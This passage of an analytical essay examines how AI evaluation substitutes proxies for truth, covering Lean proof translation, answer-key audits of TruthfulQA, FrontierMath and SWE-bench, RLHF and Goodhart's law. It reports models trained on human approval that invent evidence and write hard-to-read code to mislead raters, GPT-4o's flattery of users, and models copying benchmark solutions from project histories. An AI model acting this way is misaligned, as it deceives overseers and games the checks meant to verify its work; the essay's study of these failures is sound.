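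Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can always tell whether a definition of this general type picks out a number. This would be true even if the program could tell which other programs eventually stop running, which is already impossible. But the result concerns the worst cases. A careful translator can use a different Lean function that requires a proof that the set has a member, and can decline to translate when it finds no proof. The researchers say that a trustworthy translator must sometimes decline.

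People make mistakes in formal statements too. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2024), Huajian Xin reports an error in miniF2F, a set of problems used to test AI provers. A premise of one problem should have been that 3n leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 11. A slip in a premise can make a problem trivial. For example, swapping the 2 and the 11 would require 3n to leave a remainder of 11 when divided by 2. No n satisfies that premise, so every conclusion would follow from it.

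On the Lean project's public leaderboard for AI systems, a program verifies each submitted solution, but new problems go through a careful review before anyone can compete on them. Mathematicians can also test a definition by proving small facts about it, for example that 7 meets a definition of "prime" and 9 does not. Reservoir's *Formal Conjectures*, a collection of formal statements of open problems, accepts short proofs of this kind.

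Other loopholes are easier to close. The keyword *sorry* lets a Lean user leave out a proof, and a file can declare new axioms, but a simple search finds both. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the main files for ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026 contain neither. The release also lists twelve main formal statements, which someone still has to read.

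### How often translations fail

In 2022, Yuhuai Wu and colleagues asked OpenAI's Codex, a language model, to translate 150 competition problems from ordinary language into formal statements in Isabelle, another proof checker. They compared the results with the originals by hand and found that 38 (25.3 per cent) were perfect. Codex often failed to connect a phrase such as "the greatest possible value" with the right formal function. Codex is now long out of date, so the figure is a poor guide to current models.

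In spring 2026, Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote several Lean users who looked at the results. Meta claimed to have formalized 56 per cent of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error and put the accurate share at 0 per cent. Brian Nugent, who looked at an algebraic geometry book, thought that the project had proved only what Lean's main library already contained. These critics chose which books to examine, so their verdicts don't give an error rate for the whole project. Lean's kernel can't check whether a translation is faithful. Meta checked this mainly by asking other AI systems, an operational proxy that evidently failed on at least some of the books.

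### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The difference between checked and unchecked proofs became a practical matter on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and come from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the company is publishing Lean versions of many of the proofs and will add more, and warns that some of the results without a Lean version could contain errors.

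The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and two more relied on the same construction. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problem, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

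By late November, about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version, according to the repository. Independent checks of the rest are piecemeal. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had been formally verified.

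A Lean proof can also differ from the manuscript it accompanies. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the motion of fluids always have well-behaved solutions. It published a paper in ordinary mathematical language and a Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues found that the two do not match. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using the first m + 4 derivatives of another, while the closest theorem in the Lean code uses the first m + 5 and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code reaches a different bound by a different argument.

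A small experiment in the same article shows how this can happen. The claim to be proved was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least 0 whenever x is at least −1, which is true because the expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a bad proof that incorrectly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. The model returned a correct proof with the right factors. If the only test is whether Lean accepts the result, a model can pass by repairing or replacing the argument it was given.

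Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean code can't confirm the written Navier–Stokes proof, so the proof needs ordinary peer review. They do not claim that it is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

Someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true can rely on a formal proof without understanding how it works, as long as the theorem is stated faithfully. Anthropic's recent Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, but the theorem itself fits on one, and a reader can check that line and the definitions it uses. The proof is less useful to a mathematician who wants to learn from reading it. In September 2026, a declaration initiated by 25 Fields Medalists described solving problems as "only a tool and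 proxy" for conceptual understanding. On that view, the truth of a theorem is itself a stand-in for understanding, and a proof that nobody can read shows only that the theorem is true.

### Where else the chain can stop

Once there is a formal statement, the downward regress stops at the checker, because a formal proof is just a list of symbols that obeys certain rules. The whole proof is available, the rules cover every line, and anyone can repeat the check. A questionnaire, by contrast, is only evidence of what historians would conclude after unlimited inquiry.

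Some claims outside pure mathematics share this feature. Anyone can check a completed sudoku or confirm that a chess position is checkmate. Programmers can prove that a program meets a formal specification. In 2009, researchers used Isabelle to do this for seL4, the core of an operating system. Their proof assumed that the hardware works as described, and a specification can fail to capture what its users want, just as a formal theorem can fail to capture the intended claim.

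Ordinary program tests have part of the same advantage. A tester runs the program on chosen inputs, and a computer compares the outputs with the expected ones. But passing the tests shows only that the program works on those inputs. A program meant to sort any list could pass three tests by storing the three answers. Somebody also has to supply the expected outputs and can get them wrong, as the makers of some coding benchmarks have.

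Formal proof adds very little to claims about Caesar. A historian could take "Whoever gave Caesar the deepest wound killed him" and "Brutus gave Caesar the deepest wound" as axioms, then use Lean to confirm that they imply "Brutus killed Caesar". But she would still have to find out who gave him the deepest wound.

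## From truth to answer keys, human ratings and reward models

A proof checker can't determine whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. To test a language model on ordinary claims like this, people write questions, store the answers they believe to be correct, and have raters or another model compare the replies with the stored answers. Each step replaces one target with another, starting from truth, and researchers have measured how far the replacement differs from the original at several of these steps.

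TruthfulQA is a useful historical example because its makers documented the whole chain. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wanted to know how often models repeat popular misconceptions. A model that learns to predict text from the web may reproduce whatever people often write there, true or not. When the researchers asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 answered that you smash a mirror, and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The chain runs as follows:

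1. The model's answer is true.
2. It agrees with the reference answers that the researchers wrote.
3. A human judge labels it true.
4. GPT-judge, a model trained to predict the human labels, classifies it as true.

### The reference answers

Lin and colleagues count a claim as true only if it is literally true of the real world. "Libras have friendly personalities" is therefore false, although an astrologer would accept it. An answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model could get a perfect score for truthfulness by answering "No comment" every time. To expose this, the researchers also scored whether answers were informative. With its best prompt, the largest GPT-3 was truthful on 58 per cent of the questions, but both truthful and informative on only 21 per cent.

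The three researchers wrote all 817 questions themselves. They tested the first batch on GPT-3 and dropped the questions it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them. They took the true reference answers from Wikipedia or another published source, and searched the web for misconceptions to add to the false answers. One question, for example, asks where Walt Disney's body is. The true answers say that it was cremated, and the false ones include claims that it is frozen or buried under a theme park ride.

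Anyone can see whether an answer matches this list without knowing what happened to Disney. Agreement with an answer key therefore depends on truth only in that nobody would want to match the list unless they thought it was mostly right. But whoever writes or checks the list must be able to find out the truth about each question.

Two outsiders checked the researchers' work. One looked at a true and a false reference answer for each of 100 random questions and disagreed with the researchers about which was true on 7 per cent. The other answered 250 questions with internet access, and the researchers marked 6 per cent of the answers false. Lin and colleagues suspect that many of these disagreements were mistakes by the outsiders, who spent less than two minutes per question. The researchers revised 43 questions and estimated that people would dispute their verdicts on 2 to 6 per cent of questions.

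The second outsider's answers also supplied the benchmark's figure for human performance, 94 per cent. The other 6 per cent includes both the outsider's mistakes and any mistakes in the key, and we can separate them only by checking the source that comes with each question. That check would not reveal an error that the usual sources share.

### From human judges to GPT-judge

The researchers also judged the models' answers, without knowing which model had produced them. They gave each answer one of 13 labels, each with a score fixed in advance. "Mostly true" was worth 0.9 and "sometimes true" 0.2, and answers scoring at least 0.5 counted as true. About 80 per cent of the answers closely matched a reference answer, and another 19 per cent were tautologies, contradictions or nonsense. The researchers looked up the rest.

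These labels depend on truth for their definition, since nobody can explain labels such as "mostly true" and "false" without it, and for their measurement, since a judge needs the key or another source to apply them. A judge who doubted the key could consult its sources. But the people who wrote the key were also the judges, so a misconception they held could affect both the key and the labels without making the two disagree.

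Human judging is slow, so Lin and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3, called GPT-judge, to do it. They trained it on about 6,900 reference answers and 15,500 model answers that people had already labelled. To test it, they trained it on answers from some model families and compared its labels with human labels for another family. They report agreement of 90 to 96 per cent, which fits the results for the largest model in each family. Across all models and prompts, agreement ranged from 79.8 to 96.2 per cent.

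| Source of the answers | True, according to human judges | GPT-judge agrees with them | Agreement from always giving the more common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest GPT-3, standard prompt | 20.4% | 96.2% | 79.6% |
| Largest GPT-3, prompt asking for careful research | 58.1% | 95.1% | 58.1% |
| Largest GPT-3, prompt for a blog post | 35.7% | 79.8% | 64.3% |
| Human participant | 94% | 89.5% | 94% |

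The last row shows that such percentages can mislead. A program that called every human answer true would have agreed with the researchers more often than GPT-judge did. GPT-judge tended to reject long or qualified answers. For example, it marked false the participant's answer that in Hans Christian Andersen's fictional tale the ugly duckling becomes a swan. Careful people often answer this way, and better models may too, so GPT-judge was likely to become less reliable as the models improved.

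Some of its errors cancelled out. With the prompt for careful research, it disagreed with the human judges on one answer in twenty, but it estimated the share of true answers at 57.2 per cent, less than a point below their figure. It was therefore better at ranking models than at assessing individual answers.

Truth figures only in the rationale for GPT-judge's verdicts, because a computer can produce them without access to any truth values. Its reported accuracy measures agreement with human labels. It had also seen every question in training and was never meant for new ones. Anyone who doubts a verdict can still check the answer against the source, and Lin and colleagues continued to regard human evaluation as the gold standard.

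### Later tests of factuality

TruthfulQA has been public since 2021, so newer models may have seen its questions and answers in training. In January 2025, Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that a few simple rules about the wording of the options in its multiple-choice version could in principle pick the correct one 79.6 per cent of the time without the question. Its developers responded with a new version that has two options per question.

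Newer tests mostly avoid disputed answers. OpenAI's SimpleQA, from late 2024, has 4,326 questions, each with one short answer such as a name or a date. Two people answered every question independently, and OpenAI kept only the questions on which they agreed. It estimated that about 3 per cent of the answer key was still wrong. In 2025, Google researchers removed duplicates and unreliable answers from SimpleQA and released 1,000 of its questions as SimpleQA Verified. In November 2025, the firm Artificial Analysis introduced AA-Omniscience, which has 6,000 questions. Its scoring deducts a point for a wrong answer but nothing for declining to answer, which discourages the guessing that Kalai and colleagues complained about.

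A grader can easily tell whether "1912" matches a stored date, so these tests make the lower links more reliable. But they cover fewer kinds of claim, and a model that gets many dates right may still explain the causes of a war badly. Google's FACTS Grounding handles longer answers by changing the target. Several models judge whether an answer is supported by a document supplied with the question, so an answer can pass by repeating the document's mistakes.

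### A standard that someone can adjudicate

A month after TruthfulQA appeared, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues asked in *Truthful AI* (2021) what standard society should hold AI systems to. They wanted one that outsiders could enforce, so they rejected several targets that look attractive at first.

A ban on harmful falsehoods would require someone to trace the effects of each statement, and people who never discover they were deceived don't complain. A broader standard that also requires systems to be informative and never mislead with true statements is too vague for developers to know in advance whether a system complies.

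Honesty seems more promising, but it depends on what a system believes. An honest system states only what it believes, whereas a truthful one states only what is true. Researchers do not agree on what it means for a language model to believe something, and a developer who wanted to escape an honesty rule could build a system whose beliefs nobody can identify. The rule also has a loophole. If a system that may say only what it believes sells more hats by telling every customer that the hat suits them, training may lead it to believe that every hat suits everyone. Evans and colleagues call this strategic delusion. A truthfulness rule closes the loophole because the system would break it by praising a hat that doesn't suit the customer, whatever the system believes.

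Evans and colleagues need only the equivalence schema as their account of truth. They replace false statements as the target with *suspected falsehoods*, statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, because neither the AI system nor the people checking it can always identify what is true. They then penalise only *negligent* suspected falsehoods, those that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such when it made the statement.

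Suppose a seller's AI system claims that a hat blocks almost all ultraviolet light when it blocks only one type, UVB. Evaluators with all the evidence, including any found later, score the claim for accuracy. A group of ordinary AI systems then scores the same claim. If both scores are below a set threshold, the claim is a negligent falsehood. But if the manufacturer had faked the laboratory report and nobody could have known, the ordinary systems would give the claim a high score, and it would not count as negligent. Other systems score the claim because a company would otherwise have a reason to use a system too weak to notice its own errors.

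On questions that divide experts, such as whether minimum wages reduce employment, evaluators would penalise only overconfidence. A system could even say that the Earth seems flat to it, as long as it added that almost every scientist disagrees. This rule allows unpopular views that may turn out to be right, though Evans and colleagues worry that it could fill answers with caveats.

A negligent falsehood is by definition false, so whether a statement is one depends on the truth. The evaluators' verdict is an operational proxy for whether it is one. Evans and colleagues keep the two apart and say that every mechanism for finding the truth will make errors. They therefore want the evaluators to treat many of their verdicts as provisional, keep reviewing them, and reverse a penalty if the statement turns out to be true. Reversing a penalty on those grounds makes sense only if the verdict can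 differ from the truth.

Evans and colleagues also suggest several levels of evaluation. A free program might check any suspicious statement, and panels of experts or well-informed juries would investigate a small number in depth. Each cheaper check is meant to predict what the full investigation would find. GPT-judge similarly predicts the verdicts of human judges, but in this scheme somebody who disputes a verdict can pay for a better one. The downward regress still ends at fallible people, and they fear that political interests could capture the institution and use it for censorship.

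The scheme also requires evaluators who understand each topic at least as well as the systems they judge. In 2021, Evans and colleagues could say that a group of human experts would outperform AI on almost any question. Five years later, AI systems were finding mistakes in answer keys that experts had written.

### How often answer keys are wrong

Three audits from 2026 give some idea of the error rates in well-known keys. Their headline percentages describe very different samples.

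| Test | What the reviewers examined | Problems they found faulty | Share of the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | The original 350 problems | 147 | 42% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 problems, which one model often failed | 82 (59.4% of the sample) | At least 16.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 286 of 731 tasks, which an automatic filter flagged | 200 in a review with AI agents, 249 according to engineers | 27.4% or 34.1% |

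FrontierMath consists of very difficult mathematics problems that experts wrote and vetted for Epoch AI, a research organisation. In May 2026, Epoch announced on its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check the flags. The resulting update on 12 June addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems, according to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to systems-analysis.ru. The errors were about as common among the 50 hardest problems (38 per cent) as among the other 300 (43 per cent).

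The corrections changed how problems were worded as well as how they were marked, so 42 per cent is not the share of stored answers that were wrong. It is still surprisingly high for problems that specialists had vetted. Mathematicians can check a disputed answer by solving the problem again, but this takes several hours for a typical problem and days for the hardest.

In SWE-bench, a model gets a bug report from a real software project and has to repair the code. The answer key is a set of tests that the project's own programmers wrote for their repair, and the model's code is run against them. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified.

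OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. In 35.5 per cent of the problems, the tests required details that the task did not specify. For example, one task asks for a program to read type hints, but the tests look for a function called "get_annotation", a name that is not in the task, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In a further 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that were not in the task description. One bug report described a single fault in a function, but the tests also covered two other faults.

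The 59.4 per cent error rate is for problems that a good model kept failing, where we would expect faulty tests to be common. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 16.4 per cent. An audit of failures is also unlikely to find tests that are too easy, because a bad program that passes counts as a success and nobody looks at it.

The audit also found that models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that was not explicitly specified in the task, and the model recalled it in its reasoning from the project's release notes. Passing is evidence of having seen the solution when the answer key requires something a good programmer could not guess.

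OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. A day later, the LessWrong forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen problems from the benchmark. The most common fault was overly lenient tests, many of which barely checked the requested feature. An audit of failures would miss this type of fault.

OpenAI later reached a similar view in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30 per cent of the public tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. An automatic filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks. Reviewers did not examine the other 445 in the same depth, so any faults the filter missed would raise the figure.

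The best models had by then passed 80.3 per cent of the tasks, up from 23.3 per cent eight months earlier. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, these models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lenient tests could explain some of these passes, and copying could explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

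Passing a set of tests, like matching TruthfulQA's reference answers, is connected to truth only by the reasons for choosing it as a target. Engineers can still check whether the tests are fair by comparing them with the task, but OpenAI needed five or six engineers per task to do this. A developer who calibrates or trains a model on an unaudited answer key will reproduce the key's errors.

### Human approval and correctness

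When there is no answer key, developers often ask people whether an answer is good. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how much human approval differs from correctness after a model has trained on that approval. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the method OpenAI used for InstructGPT.) The researchers chose tasks with answer keys so that they could compare whether an answer was correct, whether a person approved it, and how much reward it earned in training.

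One task was to answer questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for the choice. The researchers trained one model for this task with a reward model based on ratings of similar arguments, and another with a reward model based on the general preferences of chatbot users. The other task was to write short programs. The raters were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program. They judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether an answer came from before or after training.

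| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that raters approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

Training made the answers hardly more accurate, but raters approved more of them. For a fair comparison, the last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first row, raters were wrong 58.5 per cent of the time after the model was trained, which is worse than guessing at random.

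The raters' comments suggest how this happened. The reading models learned to pick out or invent evidence for a wrong answer and argue for that answer consistently. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the raters' tests even when it was partly wrong.

The programming reward was based on tests rather than ratings. Raters in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests in the key. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' verdicts (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none), almost as high as the 0.63 between two raters. Correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with the raters' verdicts, so the raters diverged more from the truth than the reward did from the raters.

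In the reading task, the raters earned twice as much for a correct verdict, so they had good reason to try. But they had only three minutes for passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which most people would need a quarter of an hour to read. People without a time limit had chosen the correct answers in the key. The experiment therefore shows how people err when hurried, but not how often careful experts would have approved the same answers. The models were also small even for 2024, with about seven billion parameters.

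Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the problem from inside the model, using a probe that could recognise almost perfectly when a model deliberately trained to write flawed code was doing so. On their own models, the probe did no better than chance.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which helped weaken the reward that had limited flattery. OpenAI had released the update after standard tests looked good and users in a trial liked it, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly wrong.

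Training on tasks that a program can verify avoids the raters' weaknesses but relies on the tests. Wen's programming model, which learned to pass two easy tests, shows how this can fail.

Human approval and a reward model's score are used as targets because they are supposed to track truth. A company can count how many answers people approve without knowing which are correct. To measure how often approval is mistaken, it needs an answer key, or experts with enough time to judge the answers. For questions about a passage, this is practical for a few hundred answers but not for every answer in a training run. When even experts cannot judge an answer, nobody can check its rating against a target closer to the truth.

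### Model graders and experts

Language models now do much of the grading that people used to do. These models are far more capable than GPT-judge, but developers still usually test them by comparing their judgments with people's. In GDPval, a test OpenAI introduced in 2025, experts in 44 occupations compare a model's work with a professional's. An automatic grader agreed with the experts 66 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent agreement among the experts themselves.

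Coming this close to the experts doesn't show that a grader is nearly as good as one of them. If experts often disagree, at least some of their verdicts are wrong or a matter of taste, so agreement with them is weak evidence of being right. The comparison also doesn't show whether the grader makes the same mistakes as the experts or different ones. A model may, for instance, overlook an error that it would have made itself.

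The audit of SWE-bench Pro compared a review by AI agents with one by engineers. The agents inspected the flagged tasks several times, ran the tests and studied failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, while the engineers found 249. The two groups agreed on the category of 74 per cent of the faults that the agents identified. The engineers named lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1 per cent.

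OpenAI describes the agents' review as conservative, but this assumes that the engineers were right about the extra tasks, and they may have been too strict. Their labels were also not fully independent of the automatic analysis, because they could consult it after forming a first opinion and before choosing a label. Someone could settle the disputed tasks by writing correct and incorrect solutions and seeing which pass.

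Model graders are safer when people use them to find possible errors than when their verdicts are final. Epoch's reviewers rechecked the FrontierMath problems that the AI flagged. With this approach, a false alarm takes up some hours of a mathematician's time but does not change the answer key. A missed error is more serious, because nobody has a reason to recheck a problem that the model has passed.

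## Whether error grows along a chain of substitutes

Most of the error rates in the previous section are for single links. Someone who relies on a whole chain needs to know how far its last member can be from truth. Errors may add up from link to link or cancel out, and we can't tell which has happened from the error rates of the separate links alone.

### Yes-or-no verdicts

Suppose a chain starts with truth and continues through four substitutes, each of which agrees with the target before it on 95 of the same 100 claims. In the worst case, each substitute changes the verdict on a different five claims, so the last one disagrees with truth on 20. In the best case, later substitutes reverse every earlier change, and the last one agrees with truth on all 100.

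In an intermediate case, each link has a 5 per cent chance of reversing any verdict, regardless of what the verdict is or what happened earlier. The last verdict is then right if the number of reversals is even. In a chain of four links, 81.5 per cent of claims (0.95⁴) have no reversals, and another 1.4 per cent have two or four. After n links, the share of claims with the right verdict is (1 + 0.9ⁿ)/2, which is about 83 per cent for four links and 67 per cent for ten. As the chain gets longer, this share approaches 50 per cent, the accuracy of a coin toss.

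Cancellation happens in practice. If raters misread a few answers at random, a reward model trained on many of their verdicts can't predict those mistakes. It will tend to give the verdict most raters would give, so it may be right more often than a single rater. But if the raters share a misconception, the model will learn that too.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, built a chain for training models to write stories:

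1. Reddit users give one of two stories more votes.
2. A large "gold" judge, a language model with 32 billion parameters, predicts which story got more votes.
3. A smaller judge predicts the gold judge's choice.
4. A writing model learns to produce stories that the smaller judge prefers.

The gold judge matched the votes on 79 per cent of 1,000 pairs of stories, and a judge with 4 billion parameters matched the gold judge on 83 per cent of the same pairs. The smaller judge therefore matched the votes on between 62 and 96 per cent of the pairs. That range is wide for a chain with only two links, given that a coin toss would match half of the votes. If the errors were independent and symmetric, the smaller judge would have matched the votes on 69 per cent of the pairs.

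### Graded scores as arrows

Many substitutes give scores instead of verdicts. Suppose 100 answers each have a true accuracy score, followed by a chain of four substitute scores, and each score has a correlation of 0.9 with the next.

If we subtract the average from each of 100 scores, we can treat the results as the coordinates of an arrow in a space with 100 dimensions. Any two arrows that start at the same point lie in an ordinary plane. The correlation between two sets of scores is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, so a correlation of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of 25.8 degrees.

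Each link therefore rotates the arrow by 25.8 degrees. If all four rotations go the same way in one plane, the last arrow is 103.4 degrees from truth, the furthest that these four links can take it. The cosine of this angle is −0.23, so better answers tend to get lower scores. If later rotations undo earlier ones, the last arrow may point in the same direction as the first.

When each link adds only independent noise, every rotation is at right angles to the earlier ones. Each new score's correlation with truth is then 0.9 times the previous score's, which gives 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, after four links.

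The difference matters a great deal when someone uses the last score to pick the best of 100 answers. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. If all the scores are jointly normal, multiplying 2.51 by the correlation between the last score and the true score gives the chosen answer's expected true score, in standard deviations above the mean.

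| Links | Correlation with truth, independent noise | Expected true score, best of 100 | Correlation with truth, all rotations the same way | Expected true score, best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 2.26 | 0.90 | 2.26 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 2.03 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 1.83 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 1.65 | −0.23 | −0.58 |

An answer picked at random has an expected true score of 0, so in the worst case, choosing by the fourth substitute is worse than choosing at random, even though every link in the chain looks good on its own.

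The rotations could all go the same way if every link had the same bias. For example, experts might slightly overrate confident answers, raters might overrate them more than experts do, and a reward model might exaggerate the raters' preference. If confidence is unrelated to accuracy, this shared bias can reduce the correlation almost to zero but can't make it negative. The correlation can become negative only if the bias favours something less common in accurate answers, such as agreement with popular misconceptions.

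A chain of four equally strong links guarantees a positive correlation between its ends only if each link has a correlation above 0.924. For two links, the squares of the correlations must add up to more than 1. Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured correlations of 0.49 and 0.59 for short programs, which are far too weak to meet this condition and are compatible with any correlation between correctness and reward from −0.41 to 0.99.

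### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Doctors encountered this problem long before reward models existed. A clinical trial that counts deaths needs many patients and often several years, so researchers may instead measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size. They call this substitute measure a *surrogate endpoint*.

In the 1980s, cardiologists knew that people who had extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, and many doctors expected them to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) first gave patients the drugs, then randomly assigned those whose extra beats were suppressed to continue with a drug or take a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3 per cent), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo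 (3.5 per cent).

The drugs reduced extra beats, and people with fewer extra beats lived longer, so both links in the reasoning were sound as correlations. But the drugs could also cause fatal disturbances of the heart's rhythm, which a count of extra beats did not reveal.

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition in 1989 that would exclude such cases. Once we know a patient's surrogate endpoint, knowing which treatment the patient received must tell us nothing more about the real outcome. In symbols, if T is the outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment,

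P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

For CAST, Prentice's condition would mean that patients with equally few extra beats had the same risk of death with the drug as with the placebo, which they clearly did not. The condition is demanding, and researchers can check it only with data on the real outcome, so it depends on measurement in the same way calibration does. A surrogate that meets it for one drug may fail it for another that harms patients in a different way.

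In 2007, the statisticians Chen, Geng and Jia described the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment improves the surrogate, and improving the surrogate is good for patients, but the treatment harms them. This can happen even if the treatment affects patients only through the surrogate. Suppose a drug steadies the heartbeat of 60 patients in 100, all of whom would have survived anyway, and fatally disturbs the heartbeat of 20 others. The drug does net harm even though more patients have a steady heartbeat with it than without it, and a steady heartbeat saves some lives and never harms anyone.

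### Four forms of Goodhart's law

CAST tested the drugs because doctors were *acting* on the surrogate. Goodhart's law concerns such cases, in which people put pressure on a proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four forms, which a school that selects pupils by a mathematics test could encounter:

- *Regressional*: the pupils with the highest scores were partly lucky, so their ability is usually lower than their scores suggest.
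- *Extremal*: the relation between score and ability holds for ordinary scores but breaks down at the extremes. Perhaps the only way to answer every question in time is to memorise past papers.
- *Causal*: a teacher raises the scores by coaching pupils in exam technique, which doesn't improve their mathematics.
- *Adversarial*: pupils who want a place for other reasons find out how the school selects and cheat.

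The first form is unavoidable when a proxy is inexact, but it is fairly harmless. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the calculation. If a proxy is the true score plus independent noise, both are normal, and we measure scores from their averages, then

expected true score = proxy score × Var(truth) / [Var(truth) + Var(noise)].

For a correlation of 0.9, the fraction is 0.81, so an answer with a proxy score of 3 has an expected true score of 2.43, and one with a proxy score of 5 has 4.05. Proxy scores this high are overestimates on average, but the answer with the highest proxy score is still the best choice. After four links with independent noise, picking the answer with the highest proxy score from 10,000 instead of 100 raises the expected true score from 1.65 to 2.53. When all the rotations go the same way, it lowers the expected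 true score from −0.58 to −0.89.

So if optimizing a proxy first helps and then does harm, something other than independent normal noise must be the cause. The forum post *Constructing Goodhart* suggests trade-offs as the cause. It uses the old story of a Soviet nail factory that made tiny, useless nails because officials judged it by the number it produced. If the factory starts out badly run, aiming for more nails may improve everything. But once it has made all the easy improvements, it can produce more nails only by making them smaller or weaker.

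A comment on the post gives a numerical example. We want to maximise x + y but can measure only x, and x² + y² can't exceed 2. The best choice is x = y = 1, for a total of 2. Maximising x alone gives x = 1.41 and y = 0, so the total falls to 1.41. The example has no noise, and below the limit, raising x while y stays the same increases the total.

### Heavy-tailed error

Noise can do more damage if it isn't normally distributed. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution, as with wealth. When a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed and the true scores are not, an enormous proxy score is nearly always due to an enormous error.

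In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that in this case, even with independent errors, stricter selection eventually brings the expected true score back to the average for unselected answers. If the errors are independent and light-tailed, and answer quality has no upper limit, the expected true score rises without limit.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, ask instead whether proxy and goal remain correlated among the options with the highest proxy scores. With normal errors, this correlation shrinks very slowly towards zero. With sufficiently heavy-tailed errors, it becomes negative. For such errors, they offer a rough rule that the share of options selected should be at least √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation between proxy and goal. This allows selecting about the top half at a correlation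 of 0.9 and the top 14 per cent at 0.99, but selecting the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995. If we apply the rule to a chain of four links with independent noise, where the correlation is 0.66, the minimum share is above 100 per cent, so no selection is safe.

Developers often limit how far training can move a language model from its original behaviour, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Kwa and colleagues show that this limit doesn't protect against heavy-tailed error. Suppose that after training, one in every 10,000 of a model's replies mistakenly scores a million points. This adds 100 points to its average reward, though the other 9,999 replies are no better or worse. The KL divergence from the original model is tiny, unless such replies were astronomically rare before training.

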